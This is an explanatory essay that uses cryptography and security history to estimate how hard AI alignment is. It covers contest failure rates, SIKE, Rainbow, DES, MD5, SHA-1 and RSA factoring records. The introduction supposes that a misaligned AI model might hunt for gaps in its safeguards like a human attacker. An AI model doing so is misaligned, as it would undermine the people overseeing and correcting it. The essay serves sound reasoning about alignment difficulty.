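# What cryptography and computer security suggest about problems with intelligent adversaries, including AI alignment

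## Fixed problems, intelligent opponents and the terms needed

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Computer security is the broader work of protecting computers and their data from unauthorized access. Unlike most bridge builders, designers in both fields face opponents, some of them very able, who make a living by looking for whatever the designers missed. Both fields also have unusually good records. For decades, researchers have published designs and other researchers have published the attacks that defeat them, so it is possible to count how many published designs were broken.

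AI alignment is a much younger field. Its researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and a model that pursues other aims is misaligned. Nobody has yet completed an alignment programme for systems far more capable than people, so anyone judging an ambitious new programme has no completed one to compare it with. Some writers compare it with work in cryptography and computer security instead, since a capable misaligned model might search for gaps in its safeguards much as a human attacker would. Others doubt that alignment involves an opponent at all.

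### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example from his own work in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, who had also guessed about two years, recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished, that none of the others had needed less than seven years, and that this team was a little below average. The book took eight more years to finish and was never used.

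Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's way of forecasting the inside view, in which the forecaster reasons from the plan, the people and the progress so far. The outside view starts with the success rate in the reference class, then adjusts for what is special about the case. People rarely take the outside view unprompted. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) described decision makers' strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics.

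The textbook story illustrates the method but is weak evidence for it. Fox was speaking from memory, and Kahneman calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke. Better evidence comes from construction, where planners use reference classes to correct cost estimates. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. The method beat conventional estimates in several comparisons, but a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, and a long case study of a Danish public project found no improvement in the estimates.

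The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, defines the outside view as knowledge of how "comparable projects" actually performed. Its accuracy depends heavily on which projects are treated as comparable. Among the averages that Cantarelli and colleagues collect, rail projects overran their budgets by 40%, dams by 96% and Olympic Games by 157%, so a planner who chose the wrong class could misjudge the expected overrun by a factor of nearly four. The class has to be narrow enough that its projects are alike, but broad enough to contain a useful number of cases. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so one group of cost estimators recommends comparing such plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

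Alignment, like fusion power, is an unsolved problem whose difficulty people estimate by comparing it to other problems. Its advocates may compare it to the Moon landing, which looked wildly ambitious in 1961 and succeeded in 1969, while a sceptic may compare it to designing new ciphers. These comparisons can give very different estimates, and which one is more apt depends largely on whether something is searching for weak points in the solution.

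### One design that works, or one that withstands everything

A fixed natural problem is one whose difficulty does not change in response to attempts to solve it. The Moon's gravity was the same in 1969 as in 1961, whatever engineers had tried in between, so what they learned from a failed test stayed true. Similarly, wind and traffic can bring down a bridge, but the wind does not blow harder at a badly welded joint.

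An optimizing opponent is anything that searches, with or without intent, for inputs or actions that make a defence fail. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, contrasts programming against such an opponent with ordinary engineering. Ordinary engineers program Murphy's computer, on which whatever can go wrong sometimes does. Someone who sends messages over a network controlled by an enemy is programming Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In his foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that getting a program to do its job is straightforward and getting it to survive random faults is much harder. Getting it to survive an intelligent adversary is, in his view, different from any other kind of programming.

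The difference has a simple logical form. An engineer needs this to be true:

There is a design *d* such that *d* works.

A security designer needs this:

There is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that the opponent can find, *d* withstands *a*.

The contrast is slightly less sharp in practice, since a bridge also has to withstand every load in some range. But the engineer can specify that range beforehand and add a margin, whereas nobody can list every attack a stranger might think of. It is also hard to tell whether a design can withstand every attack, because even a thousand failed attacks don't rule out one that works, and one is enough to break it.

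Even short protocols can contain serious errors that go unnoticed for years. The protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss are fixed exchanges of about two to five messages that computers on a network use to establish who they are talking to. One from 1982 contained a serious error that no one noticed for twelve years. Needham and Michael Schroeder published another in 1978, and seventeen years passed before Gavin Lowe pointed out an attack on it. Adding the names of the parties to the messages fixed the problem.

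An error can stay hidden for a long time in something short, or never show up in daily use, because the inputs that trigger it can be a tiny fraction of those possible. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has 2^8,000 possible inputs, roughly 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input is bad with a chance of about one in 10^2,300, and a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program may still be able to construct one. Yudkowsky adds that the hostility matters less than the optimization, because any process that systematically selects for strange states will reach states that accident would not. This is why the definition of an optimizing opponent leaves out intent.

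### A hundred places for a flaw

A simple example shows how much difference the opponent makes. Suppose a design has 100 places where a flaw could occur, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that the design has no flaws is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it has at least one is about 63%.

If each flaw causes a failure about once in a million days of ordinary use, it has about a 0.1% chance of causing one within 1,000 days. The design has one flaw on average (100 places times 1%), so its chance of failing in that time is also about 0.1%, which would please most builders. Against an opponent who finds any flaw that exists, the same design has a 63% chance of failing, more than 600 times as high. A test in ordinary use would hardly have distinguished this design from a perfect one.

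The size of the gap depends on the assumptions, and it moves a long way when they change:

| Assumption | Failure in 1,000 days of ordinary use | Failure against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 places instead of 100 | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| The opponent finds any given flaw with a chance of only 10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| All 100 places are flawed together (chance 1%) or none is | 0.1% | 1% |
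| An attack needs two flaws, and any two will do | under 0.0001% | 26% |

The opponent's 63% chance of finding a flaw depends most on the assumption that flaws are independent. If flaws instead occur all together or not at all, say because they share one cause, that chance drops to 1%, while the ordinary user's chance barely changes. The assumption that the opponent can search without limit matters nearly as much. Ordinary use amounts to a very poor search, with a 0.1% chance of finding a given flaw, and a real attacker's chance falls somewhere between that and certainty.

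Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an earlier, related example in which both sides have limited time to search. A product has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds many more, but probably not that one. Anderson wrote that the defender would find 100,000 bugs and so have a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. His own inputs give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the defender is worse off than he said.

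He also considers what could reduce the attacker's advantage. If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times the effort, which is still far less than the defender needs. If half the dangerous bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) might remove all of that type at once. And if the part of the system that security depends on is small enough, the defender can hope to find every bug in it. The last two remedies correspond to the table's rows on shared causes and fewer places.

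In *The worst truism in information security*, the software engineer Alex Gaynor disputes the assumption that a single flaw is fatal, arguing that defenders don't need an invulnerable system, only one that costs more to break into than the attacker would gain. Dividing a program into compartments, for example, forces an attacker to find several flaws and chain them together. The table's last row allows for this, and its 26% is much better than 63% but still far from 0.1%. Gaynor's argument also assumes that the attacker weighs costs and has easier targets elsewhere, which is true of most thieves but less obviously true of a government after one particular secret.

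### The vocabulary of cryptography

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. The key is a short piece of secret information that controls the process, so two people who use the same cipher with different keys cannot read each other's messages. In symmetric cryptography, the sender and the receiver share one key. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that person, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. The scheme works only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one.

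A signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the public key can check the value, but only the private key's holder can produce it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length fingerprint. A good one makes it infeasible to find data that match a given fingerprint, or two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. A well-run website stores fingerprints of its users' passwords instead of the passwords themselves, so a thief who copies the file cannot read the passwords directly.

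Ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes are primitives, the basic components engineers use to build larger systems. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break cryptographic designs.

A primitive has a security level of *n* bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n operations. Trying every key is always possible, so a cipher with a 128-bit key has a level of at most 128 bits. That is ample, since a machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. The level can fall suddenly if someone finds a better attack, and it never rises just because time has passed.

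Cryptographers call a design broken when someone knows an attack that takes less work than the designers promised, whether or not anyone could carry it out. An attack that takes 2^100 operations would break a cipher with a promised security level of 128 bits, although the machine just described would still need about 40 billion years to finish it. Other breaks are practical. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, passed on an analysis of the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a communication standard for electricity grids. Its designers had used a home-made function to authenticate messages. The analysts recovered the secret key with four queries and about 2^25 (34 million) simple operations, which take an ordinary laptop about a second. A count of "broken" designs that includes both kinds is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

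A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to those who could fix it. *Schneider on Security*, a text on the principles of the field, defines vulnerability more widely to include any unintended aspect of a system's design, implementation or configuration. The wider definition is useful because attackers seldom attack the mathematics. Schneier compares a system to a chain, because a faulty random number generator can ruin a product whose cipher is excellent. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from blunders in design and management. For example, one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of credit on each token but not the tariff, so tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent kept the meter running almost forever.

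### What to assume about the attacker

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. It narrows "every attack that the opponent can find" to a defined set that a designer can work with. *Schneider on Security* advises writing the threat model first, because a designer who chooses the defences before working out what they resist may have defended against the wrong adversary.

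In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, translates the second as saying that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the attacker knows the design and make security depend only on the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". One practical reason for the principle is that users can replace a stolen key quickly, whereas replacing a stolen design means rebuilding everything that depends on it. The principle does not require designers to publish their methods. As Petitcolas points out, they only have to treat the method as public while creating it.

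According to *Gaming Security by Obscurity*, modern cryptographers tacitly make a stronger assumption. They limit the attacker's computing power but not the attacker's ingenuity, so they assume the attacker will find any program that breaks the system. This is the unlimited search of the 100-flaw example, and the paper questions whether it is realistic. It plainly exaggerates what actual attackers can do, since errors in published protocols went undiscovered for twelve and seventeen years. The assumption is easier to defend as a rule for designers, because they cannot know how clever the attacker will be, and a design that meets it does not rely on the attacker failing to find a flaw.

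Designers are also poor judges of their own work. *Schneier's Law* (2011) restates Schneier's long-standing observation that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create a cipher that he himself cannot break. Schneier traces the general idea to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 on how many people with a slight knowledge of ciphers felt sure they could construct an undecipherable one. Schneier's narrower point is that people treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is strong. A comment under the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a scheme he thought would defeat any intelligence agency, and years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in easy codebreaking.

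The same difficulty applies to repairs. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no training in cryptography who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the second version in two days. The title refers to a more serious outcome, in which a weak design passes a short review and nobody looks at it again.

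Suppose, with invented figures, that one new cipher in ten is sound. If a designer can never break his own ciphers, his failure to break one leaves the chance that it is sound at 10%. Now suppose that outside analysts break nine out of ten unsound designs. Of every 100 ciphers, they will pass the 10 sound ones and 9 of the 90 unsound ones, so a cipher that survives their analysis has a 10 in 19 chance of being sound, or about 53%.

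## How often new ciphers fail in public contests

Public contests provide data for estimating the chance that a new cipher is sound. Since the 1970s, governments and research groups have chosen many of their ciphers by inviting anyone to submit a design and anyone else to attack it. Contest entries are an unusually good sample because the organizer usually publishes the full list before most of the attacks begin, whereas a list of ciphers taken from textbooks would leave out most of the failures.

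### How a contest works

The organizer publishes a call stating what kind of primitive it wants, how secure entries must be and when they are due. Each team submits a full specification and working code. The organizer rejects incomplete entries and publishes the rest, and the first attacks often appear within hours. After about a year, the organizer publishes a shorter list, the remaining teams make small changes to their designs, and the attacks resume. After two or more rounds, the organizer picks one or more winners.

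Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, surveyed the main contests and how fast each one narrowed its list. Daniel J. Bernstein is a cryptographer who has entered several contests and organized one, CAESAR. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran four of these six:

| Contest | What it was looking for | Years | Designs left at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | a general-purpose cipher | 1998–2000 | 15, 5, 1 |
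| eSTREAM | ciphers for continuous streams of data | 2005–2008 | 34, 27, 16, 8 |
| SHA-3 | a hash function | 2008–2012 | 51, 14, 5, 1 |
| CAESAR | ciphers that also detect tampering | 2014–2019 | 56, 29, 15, 7, 6 |
| NIST post-quantum | public-key encryption and signatures | from 2017 | 69, 26, 15, then 4 chosen and 4 kept for study |
| NIST lightweight | ciphers for small devices | 2019–2023 | 56, 32, 10, 1 |

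Cryptanalysts broke five of the 15 entries in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) contest within 12 months. From this, Bernstein makes a first estimate that about a third of new designs are broken in their first year, though he says the estimate needs much more data. NIST named five finalists after 14 months and chose the winner, Rijndael, 14 months after that. Some European cryptographers thought this was too fast and that the finalists had received very little analysis compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES, the previous US standard.

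Few people can do cryptanalysis, and a contest divides their time among dozens of designs, many of which would not exist without the contest. Bernstein therefore doubts that the average entry gets more scrutiny than it would have without one. One of the eight eSTREAM winners, F-FCSR, turned out to be very easy to break, and the organizers removed it five months after choosing it. The CAESAR organizers took longer to decide, and nobody had publicly broken any of their six winners in almost five years when Bernstein wrote his survey.

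### The 69 entries to NIST's post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer would do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, fast enough to break the public-key cryptography that most of the internet relies on. In December 2016, NIST called for replacements that could withstand such a computer. Teams had submitted 82 designs by the end of 2017, and NIST accepted 69 as complete.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of the 69 entries had been broken by 1 November 2023, about six years later. Most entries came in several sizes, and the smaller ones ran faster but were easier to attack. Bernstein called a design broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to attack than AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, because NIST had set that as the minimum. This is narrower than the usual definition, which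 counts a design as broken if it is weaker than its designers promised. For example, one attack reduced the number of operations needed to break the largest versions of a signature scheme called SPHINCS+ to 2^217, when its designers had aimed for 2^256. The attack did not affect the smallest version, so Bernstein counted the scheme as unbroken.

It isn't always clear how much computation an attack takes, since researchers measure it in different units. NIST estimated that breaking AES-128 takes 2^143 gates, or elementary logical operations. From the literature, Bernstein estimated that breaking an entry called EMBLEM takes between 2^96 and 2^136. Because that whole range is below 2^143, he counted EMBLEM as broken. The range for another entry, NTRU, was 2^118 to 2^166, and he counted it as unbroken, as he did every doubtful case.

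| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Broken by a practical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 (48%) | 23 (33%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 (25%) | 6 (13%) |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 (36%) | 4 (14%) |
| Of those 48, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) | 2 (10%) |

The last column is a tally from the attack costs Bernstein lists. It includes an attack if researchers carried it out or if it needs at most about 2^43 operations, which would take an ordinary computer a few hours.

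Bernstein counts 21 of the 69 entries as broken during the first round, which lasted about 13 months. He is a persistent critic of NIST and helped to break four of the entries himself, so his count is worth checking against NIST's own list of designs broken in that round, which contains 18 of his 21. The list omits EMBLEM, a borderline case, and two designs whose teams had already moved to versions that avoided the attack.

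Bernstein compared these results with three optimistic hypotheses. The first was that at least 90% of all entries would be secure, because their designers would already have removed any weakness they could find. The second was that at least 90% of the designs that survived a round of public attack would be secure, and the third was that the same would be true of designs chosen by an organization that puts security first. The results count against all three. If each of NIST's 28 choices had independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of ten or more failures would have been about 1 in 4,000.

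Of the 33 broken designs, 23 fell to practical attacks. One team recovered a key for DAGS in 20 minutes, and another forged signatures for WalnutDSA in under a second. The attack on SRTPI ran faster than the legitimate recipient could decrypt the message. A few of the practical attacks were less damaging, such as the one on Giophantus, which usually lets an attacker tell encrypted messages apart but does not recover the key. Some of the other breaks were only theoretical. The best attack on LEDAkem needs about 2^97 operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second about five billion years.

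### Why NIST's choices did worse than the designs it passed over

NIST had said that security would be the most important factor in its decisions. Yet 10 of the 28 designs it chose for round two later fell, compared with 2 of the 20 unbroken designs it left out. (NIST's published list has only 26 names. Bernstein counts merged designs separately and leaves out two that were new versions of earlier entries.)

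Bernstein calculated that a blindfolded chimpanzee throwing darts at the list would have had less than a 1% chance of doing as badly as NIST, whatever the underlying failure rate. This probably overstates the evidence, because his figure is the chance both that at least ten of the chosen designs fail and that no more than 12 of all 48 do. If one takes the 12 failures as given, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least ten of them about 4% of the time.

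Bernstein points out that the failures were also correlated. Four of NIST's choices used rank-metric codes, and a single paper broke all four. Another paper broke two more, and a single paper also broke both of the designs that failed among those NIST left out. If designs broken by the same paper count as one, 6 of NIST's 24 choices failed, against 1 of the 19 designs it left out, and a random choice would do at least that badly about 9% of the time. Practical attacks broke 4 of the 28 chosen designs and 2 of the 20 others, which is hardly any gap. NIST may have been unlucky, but these figures give no evidence that its selection made the remaining designs safer on average.

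If the gap is real, one explanation is speed. Designers can make most schemes faster by shrinking the keys or repeating the scrambling steps fewer times, but both make an attack easier. A contest that rewards speed may therefore favour designs that are only just strong enough. Something like this happened in the AES contest, where critics dismissed one finalist, Serpent, as too slow. Serpent repeated its scrambling step 32 times, although by Bernstein's reading of current attacks 12 would have been enough for 128-bit security. The winner, Rijndael, used 10 repetitions where about 8 were needed, a much thinner margin that has so far been sufficient.

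NIST passed over 20 designs, three of them because they were too inefficient. Two of those three came from a half-joking proposal to keep using RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, with keys of about a terabyte. Such entries are very hard to break but almost useless, so they lower the share of broken designs in the group NIST passed over.

Another explanation is that cryptanalysts prefer to attack designs that might become standards, so the ones NIST passed over may be just as weak but less studied. Six more breaks among those 20 would reverse the comparison. The evidence is mixed. When one team found an attack that applied to three related signature schemes, it calculated the computation required only for the one NIST had chosen. But several of the rejected designs closely resemble chosen ones, so an attack on one often works on the other. Bernstein thinks both explanations could be true.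 They are hard to test because NIST did not publish how much weight it gave to speed or any other factor.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the later failures were complete breaks of designs that had advanced far in the contest. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme whose security depended on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. In July 2020 NIST named it one of seven finalists, three of which were signature schemes. Ward Beullens's 2022 paper *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* described an attack that computes the secret key from the public key. For the smallest version of Rainbow, the attack took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop.

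SIKE let two parties agree on a secret key. It used isogenies, which are maps between curves of a certain type, and was attractive because its keys were very small. The method behind it dated from 2011. Cloudflare and Google had tried SIKE in a large experiment, and one article promoted it as "a decade unscathed". On 5 July 2022, NIST announced its first four standards and kept SIKE and three other candidates for a fourth round.

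About four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on SIKE that broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale independently found another attack. Researchers later took 11 seconds to break the largest version, which its designers had expected to withstand 2^256 operations. Lengthening the key, the usual remedy for a weakened cipher, clearly would not have helped.

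Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) write in the NIST report *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that the attacks "completely undermined" SIKE's security claims and that attempts to repair it failed. To agree on a key, each party had to publish extra information about its secret, and the attacks used that information. SQIsign, a related signature scheme, does not publish it, and the attacks do not work on SQIsign.

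SIKE went eleven years without a serious attack, and then the best known attack went from infeasible to trivial in one step. Some experts had warned about SIKE, but the published attacks had not been getting steadily closer to breaking it. The eleven years had looked like good evidence that it was secure, but they mostly showed that the people who looked had not found the right idea, which is weak evidence if few people looked.

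In the contests' defense, both designs were broken before NIST had standardized them, and the rounds exist to find such breaks. NIST chose four designs as standards in July 2022 and added a fifth, HQC, in March 2025. Bernstein's tables list all five as unbroken as of November 2023. But five designs are a small sample, and SIKE survived for longer than some of them have existed.

### Forty more signature schemes

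Two of the three signature schemes that NIST chose in 2022 rely on the same kind of mathematical problem, so NIST asked for more designs, preferably based on a different kind. It received 50 by the June 2023 deadline and accepted 40. The day after NIST published the entries, Apon (2023) was already tallying claimed attacks in *Battle Report (first 30 hours, Add'l Sigs Round 1)*.

*NIST's Post-Quantum Signature On-Ramp Process*, an overview by the security company ISARA, counted 13 of the 40 signature schemes as broken before a NIST conference in April 2024, or 33% in about nine months. Attacks broke 33% of the AES entries in that contest's first year, and 30% of the entries in the first post-quantum contest in about 13 months. These rates are probably so close partly by luck, since the AES figure rests on only five broken designs and ISARA's count is rougher than Bernstein's. But the contests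 span 25 years and several kinds of primitive, and there is no sign that first-year failures have become rarer.

This first-year rate partly reflects which schemes enter. Alagic and colleagues explain that NIST accepted any complete entry, even if there was a known attack on it. Before publishing the entries, NIST told the 3WISE team about an attack on their scheme. The team agreed that it was insecure but left it in, hoping that studying it would advance cryptanalysis. Smith-Tone (2023) broke its smallest version within a few seconds and concluded that no key size could fix the scheme. Two other entries, DME-Sign and Enhanced pqsigRM, were successors to designs that cryptanalysts had broken in the earlier contest. Cryptanalysts published attacks on the successors too, and NIST dropped both.

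A careful team of experts should therefore expect to do better than the average entrant, though it is hard to say how much better. The 25% failure rate among designs that survived the first round is a better guide than the overall rate, because most of the hopeless entries were gone by then. But those later failures include SIKE and Rainbow, which nobody had regarded as hopeless.

NIST kept 14 designs in October 2024. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) report that nine of them advanced to a third round in May 2026. One of the nine, HAWK, has since dropped out after Anthropic used its Claude Mythos model to weaken it. The third round is expected to last about two years, according to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*.

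The remaining designs also suggest a link between efficiency and weakness. One of them, UOV, is about 25 years old, and its main drawback is a very large public key. Three others, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, are variants of UOV that add mathematical structure to make the key smaller, but this structure can also help an attacker. In *History*, a log of attacks on these schemes, Wiggers marks six versions of SNOVA and one of MAYO as broken. The attacks have also weakened UOV, but its two smallest versions still have about 128 and 159 bits of security, compared with about 113 for the broken version of MAYO.

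This only partly fits the idea that designers give up security for efficiency. Alagic and colleagues note that when SNOVA came under attack in the first round, the versions that survived were the ones with the smallest public keys. NIST kept SNOVA in the contest despite its history, partly because its team could probably repair the other versions with little downside. Bernstein's count leaves out such repairs because he judged each design as its team first submitted it. A design listed as broken in his tables may therefore have a secure successor, although the successor may also be broken, as happened with DME and pqsigRM.

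### Unbroken so far

A design counts as unbroken when nobody has published a break, which is not the same as being secure. Bernstein puts the difference into a formula. Let p(M) be the chance that someone publishes a break within M months of a design's appearance, and p(∞) the chance that someone ever does. If a contest picks its winner at random from the designs that are still unbroken after 36 months, the chance that the winner is breakable is

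(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Suppose cryptanalysts break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first three years and 10 more in the next twelve years. The winner then has at least a 10 in 900 chance of being breakable, or about 1.1%. Bernstein remarks that cryptographers worry about a 1 in 2^64 chance that a user picks a weak key, but do not obviously worry about this much larger risk.

The same calculation for the post-quantum contest, using the end of round one instead of 36 months, gives 12 in 48, or 25%. This is a minimum because it includes only breaks published by November 2023.

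Lattices are the largest source of doubt. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and 12 of NIST's 28 second-round choices rely on the difficulty of finding certain points in one. Bernstein notes that attacks on lattice problems improved every year from 2018 to 2023. NIST's main standard for encryption, Kyber, is a lattice design. Its designers estimated that breaking the smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 gates. The low end of that range is below the 2^143 gates estimated for AES-128. NIST argued that the attack also needs a lot of slow memory access, which would add roughly 20 to 40 bits of security. Bernstein considers NIST's accounting poorly defined, but he followed it and counted Kyber as unbroken. A large improvement in lattice attacks could break many of these designs at once, just as a single paper broke the four that used rank-metric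 codes.

None of the 33 breaks used a quantum attack, although the contest was meant to find designs that could withstand one. Quantum computers may not help against designs like these, quantum attacks may exist but be too hard to find, or NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking. An attack could count as a break if it needed fewer than about 2^128 ordinary operations or about 2^64 quantum ones. For almost all the designs, the best known attacks were closer to the first target, so cryptanalysts who wanted a result had good reason to work on ordinary attacks. If the rules did discourage work on quantum attacks, the surviving designs have been tested much less against quantum attackers than one would expect after six years of public scrutiny.

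## How deployed ciphers wear out, and what the lasting ones share

A contest ends when the organizer picks a winner, but cryptanalysts keep attacking the winner for as long as people use it. Few widely used designs have collapsed within weeks, as SIKE did. Most have weakened over years or decades, some because computers got faster and others because someone found a better attack.

### A key that was too short

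The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key, so an attacker has 2^56 keys to try, or about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had just introduced the idea of public-key cryptography, objected that this was too few. They estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, but the standard's defenders disputed the estimate. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

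The rest of the design held up much better. Cryptanalysts found faster attacks in the early 1990s, but the best one needed about nine trillion blocks of known text encrypted under a single key, which hardly any attacker could collect. Banks kept DES in service for decades by running it three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES. This lengthened the key but still encrypted data in 64-bit blocks. With blocks that short, chance repetitions begin to leak information after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes. Bernstein considers both the key size and the block size exploitable, and says repeated denials of the problem delayed stronger ciphers for decades.

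### Hash functions that weakened in public

Finding a collision, meaning two pieces of data with the same fingerprint, is easier than finding a key of the same length, because each new fingerprint can match any of the earlier ones. An *n*-bit hash function therefore offers at most about *n*/2 bits of security against collisions. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit fingerprints, so it began with 64 bits of security. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints and began with 80 bits.

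In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's core component and advised against using MD5 for signatures. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the full function in 2004. The next year, Wang's team described an attack that would find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 operations instead of 2^80. Nobody produced a SHA-1 collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and CWI used about 2^63 operations to make two PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

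Users of MD5 had eight years between Dobbertin's warning and the first full collision, and users of SHA-1 had twelve years' warning. Hash functions and most ciphers repeat a simple step many times, so cryptanalysts can practise on versions with fewer steps. Everyone else can follow their progress by how many steps they have broken, but SIKE offered no similar measure.

The breaks were also more limited than "break" suggests. A collision lets a forger prepare two documents with the same fingerprint, persuade someone to sign the harmless one and attach the signature to the other. But nobody has a practical way to create a document that matches an MD5 fingerprint someone else has already chosen.

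### RSA and longer keys

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can compute the private key. In 1977, Martin Gardner used his *Scientific American* column to challenge readers to decrypt a message protected by a 129-digit number. Rivest, one of RSA's three inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, about 600 volunteers factored the 129-digit number after about eight months of work.

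Most of the error came from assuming a slow factoring method. In their 1978 paper, the inventors gave a running-time formula for a faster one, which implies about 20,000 years for the 129-digit number on a machine that does a million steps a second. The volunteers used the equivalent of roughly 5,000 years on such a machine, so the formula's estimate was only a few times too high. The forecast also didn't account for hundreds of strangers sharing the work over the internet.

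The public record has risen steadily ever since:

| Year | Size of the number | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 330 bits | a few days on a $500,000 machine |
| 1994 | 426 bits | about eight months on volunteers' computers |
| 1999 | 512 bits | about seven months, ending on a supercomputer |
| 2009 | 768 bits | about 2,000 years of one processor core's time |
| 2020 | 829 bits | several months on tens of thousands of computers |
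| 3 September 2026 | 862 bits | about 13 years of one GPU's time |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 bits | about 30 years of one GPU's time |

Old factoring records soon become easy to repeat. *Factoring RSA100* (2025) reports repeating the 1991 computation in 23 minutes with free software, and Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* does it in under a minute on one data-centre GPU (a graphics chip). For the 512-bit number, the final stages alone took nine days on a Cray supercomputer, according to *Integer factorization records*. The Paderborn program factored the same number in about 700 GPU-hours.

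Both records of September 2026 came from engineers who used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to GPUs. Eric Lu of the company Cognition set the first, at an estimated cost of $414,000. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) stresses that Lu used a known algorithm and made its most expensive stage about ten times cheaper. Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the second in *RSA-896* (2026), and *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days.

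The long-run trend suggests that the two AI-assisted records in 16 days were not a sudden acceleration. Between 1994 and early 2020 the record rose by about 16 bits a year. At that pace it would have passed 930 bits by September 2026, so the new records still fell slightly short of the old trend. The record depends partly on whether anyone spends the money to break it, and for six years nobody had published a larger factorization.

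For large numbers, the fastest known method is the number field sieve. The work it needs to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

The formula is approximate, but it fits recent experience. It makes the 862-bit number 2.6 times as hard to factor as the 829-bit one, and a member of the team that set the 2020 record told Scientific American to expect a factor of about three (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). It also makes a 1,024-bit number about 30 times as hard as an 896-bit one. Factoring a 1,024-bit number is within reach of a government, and McPherrin agrees (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, 2026). Kovacs reports that AI has since lowered the cost further (*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026).

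A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one and would take one GPU about a trillion years. Rumours spread in November 2026 that AI had broken RSA, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they were false.

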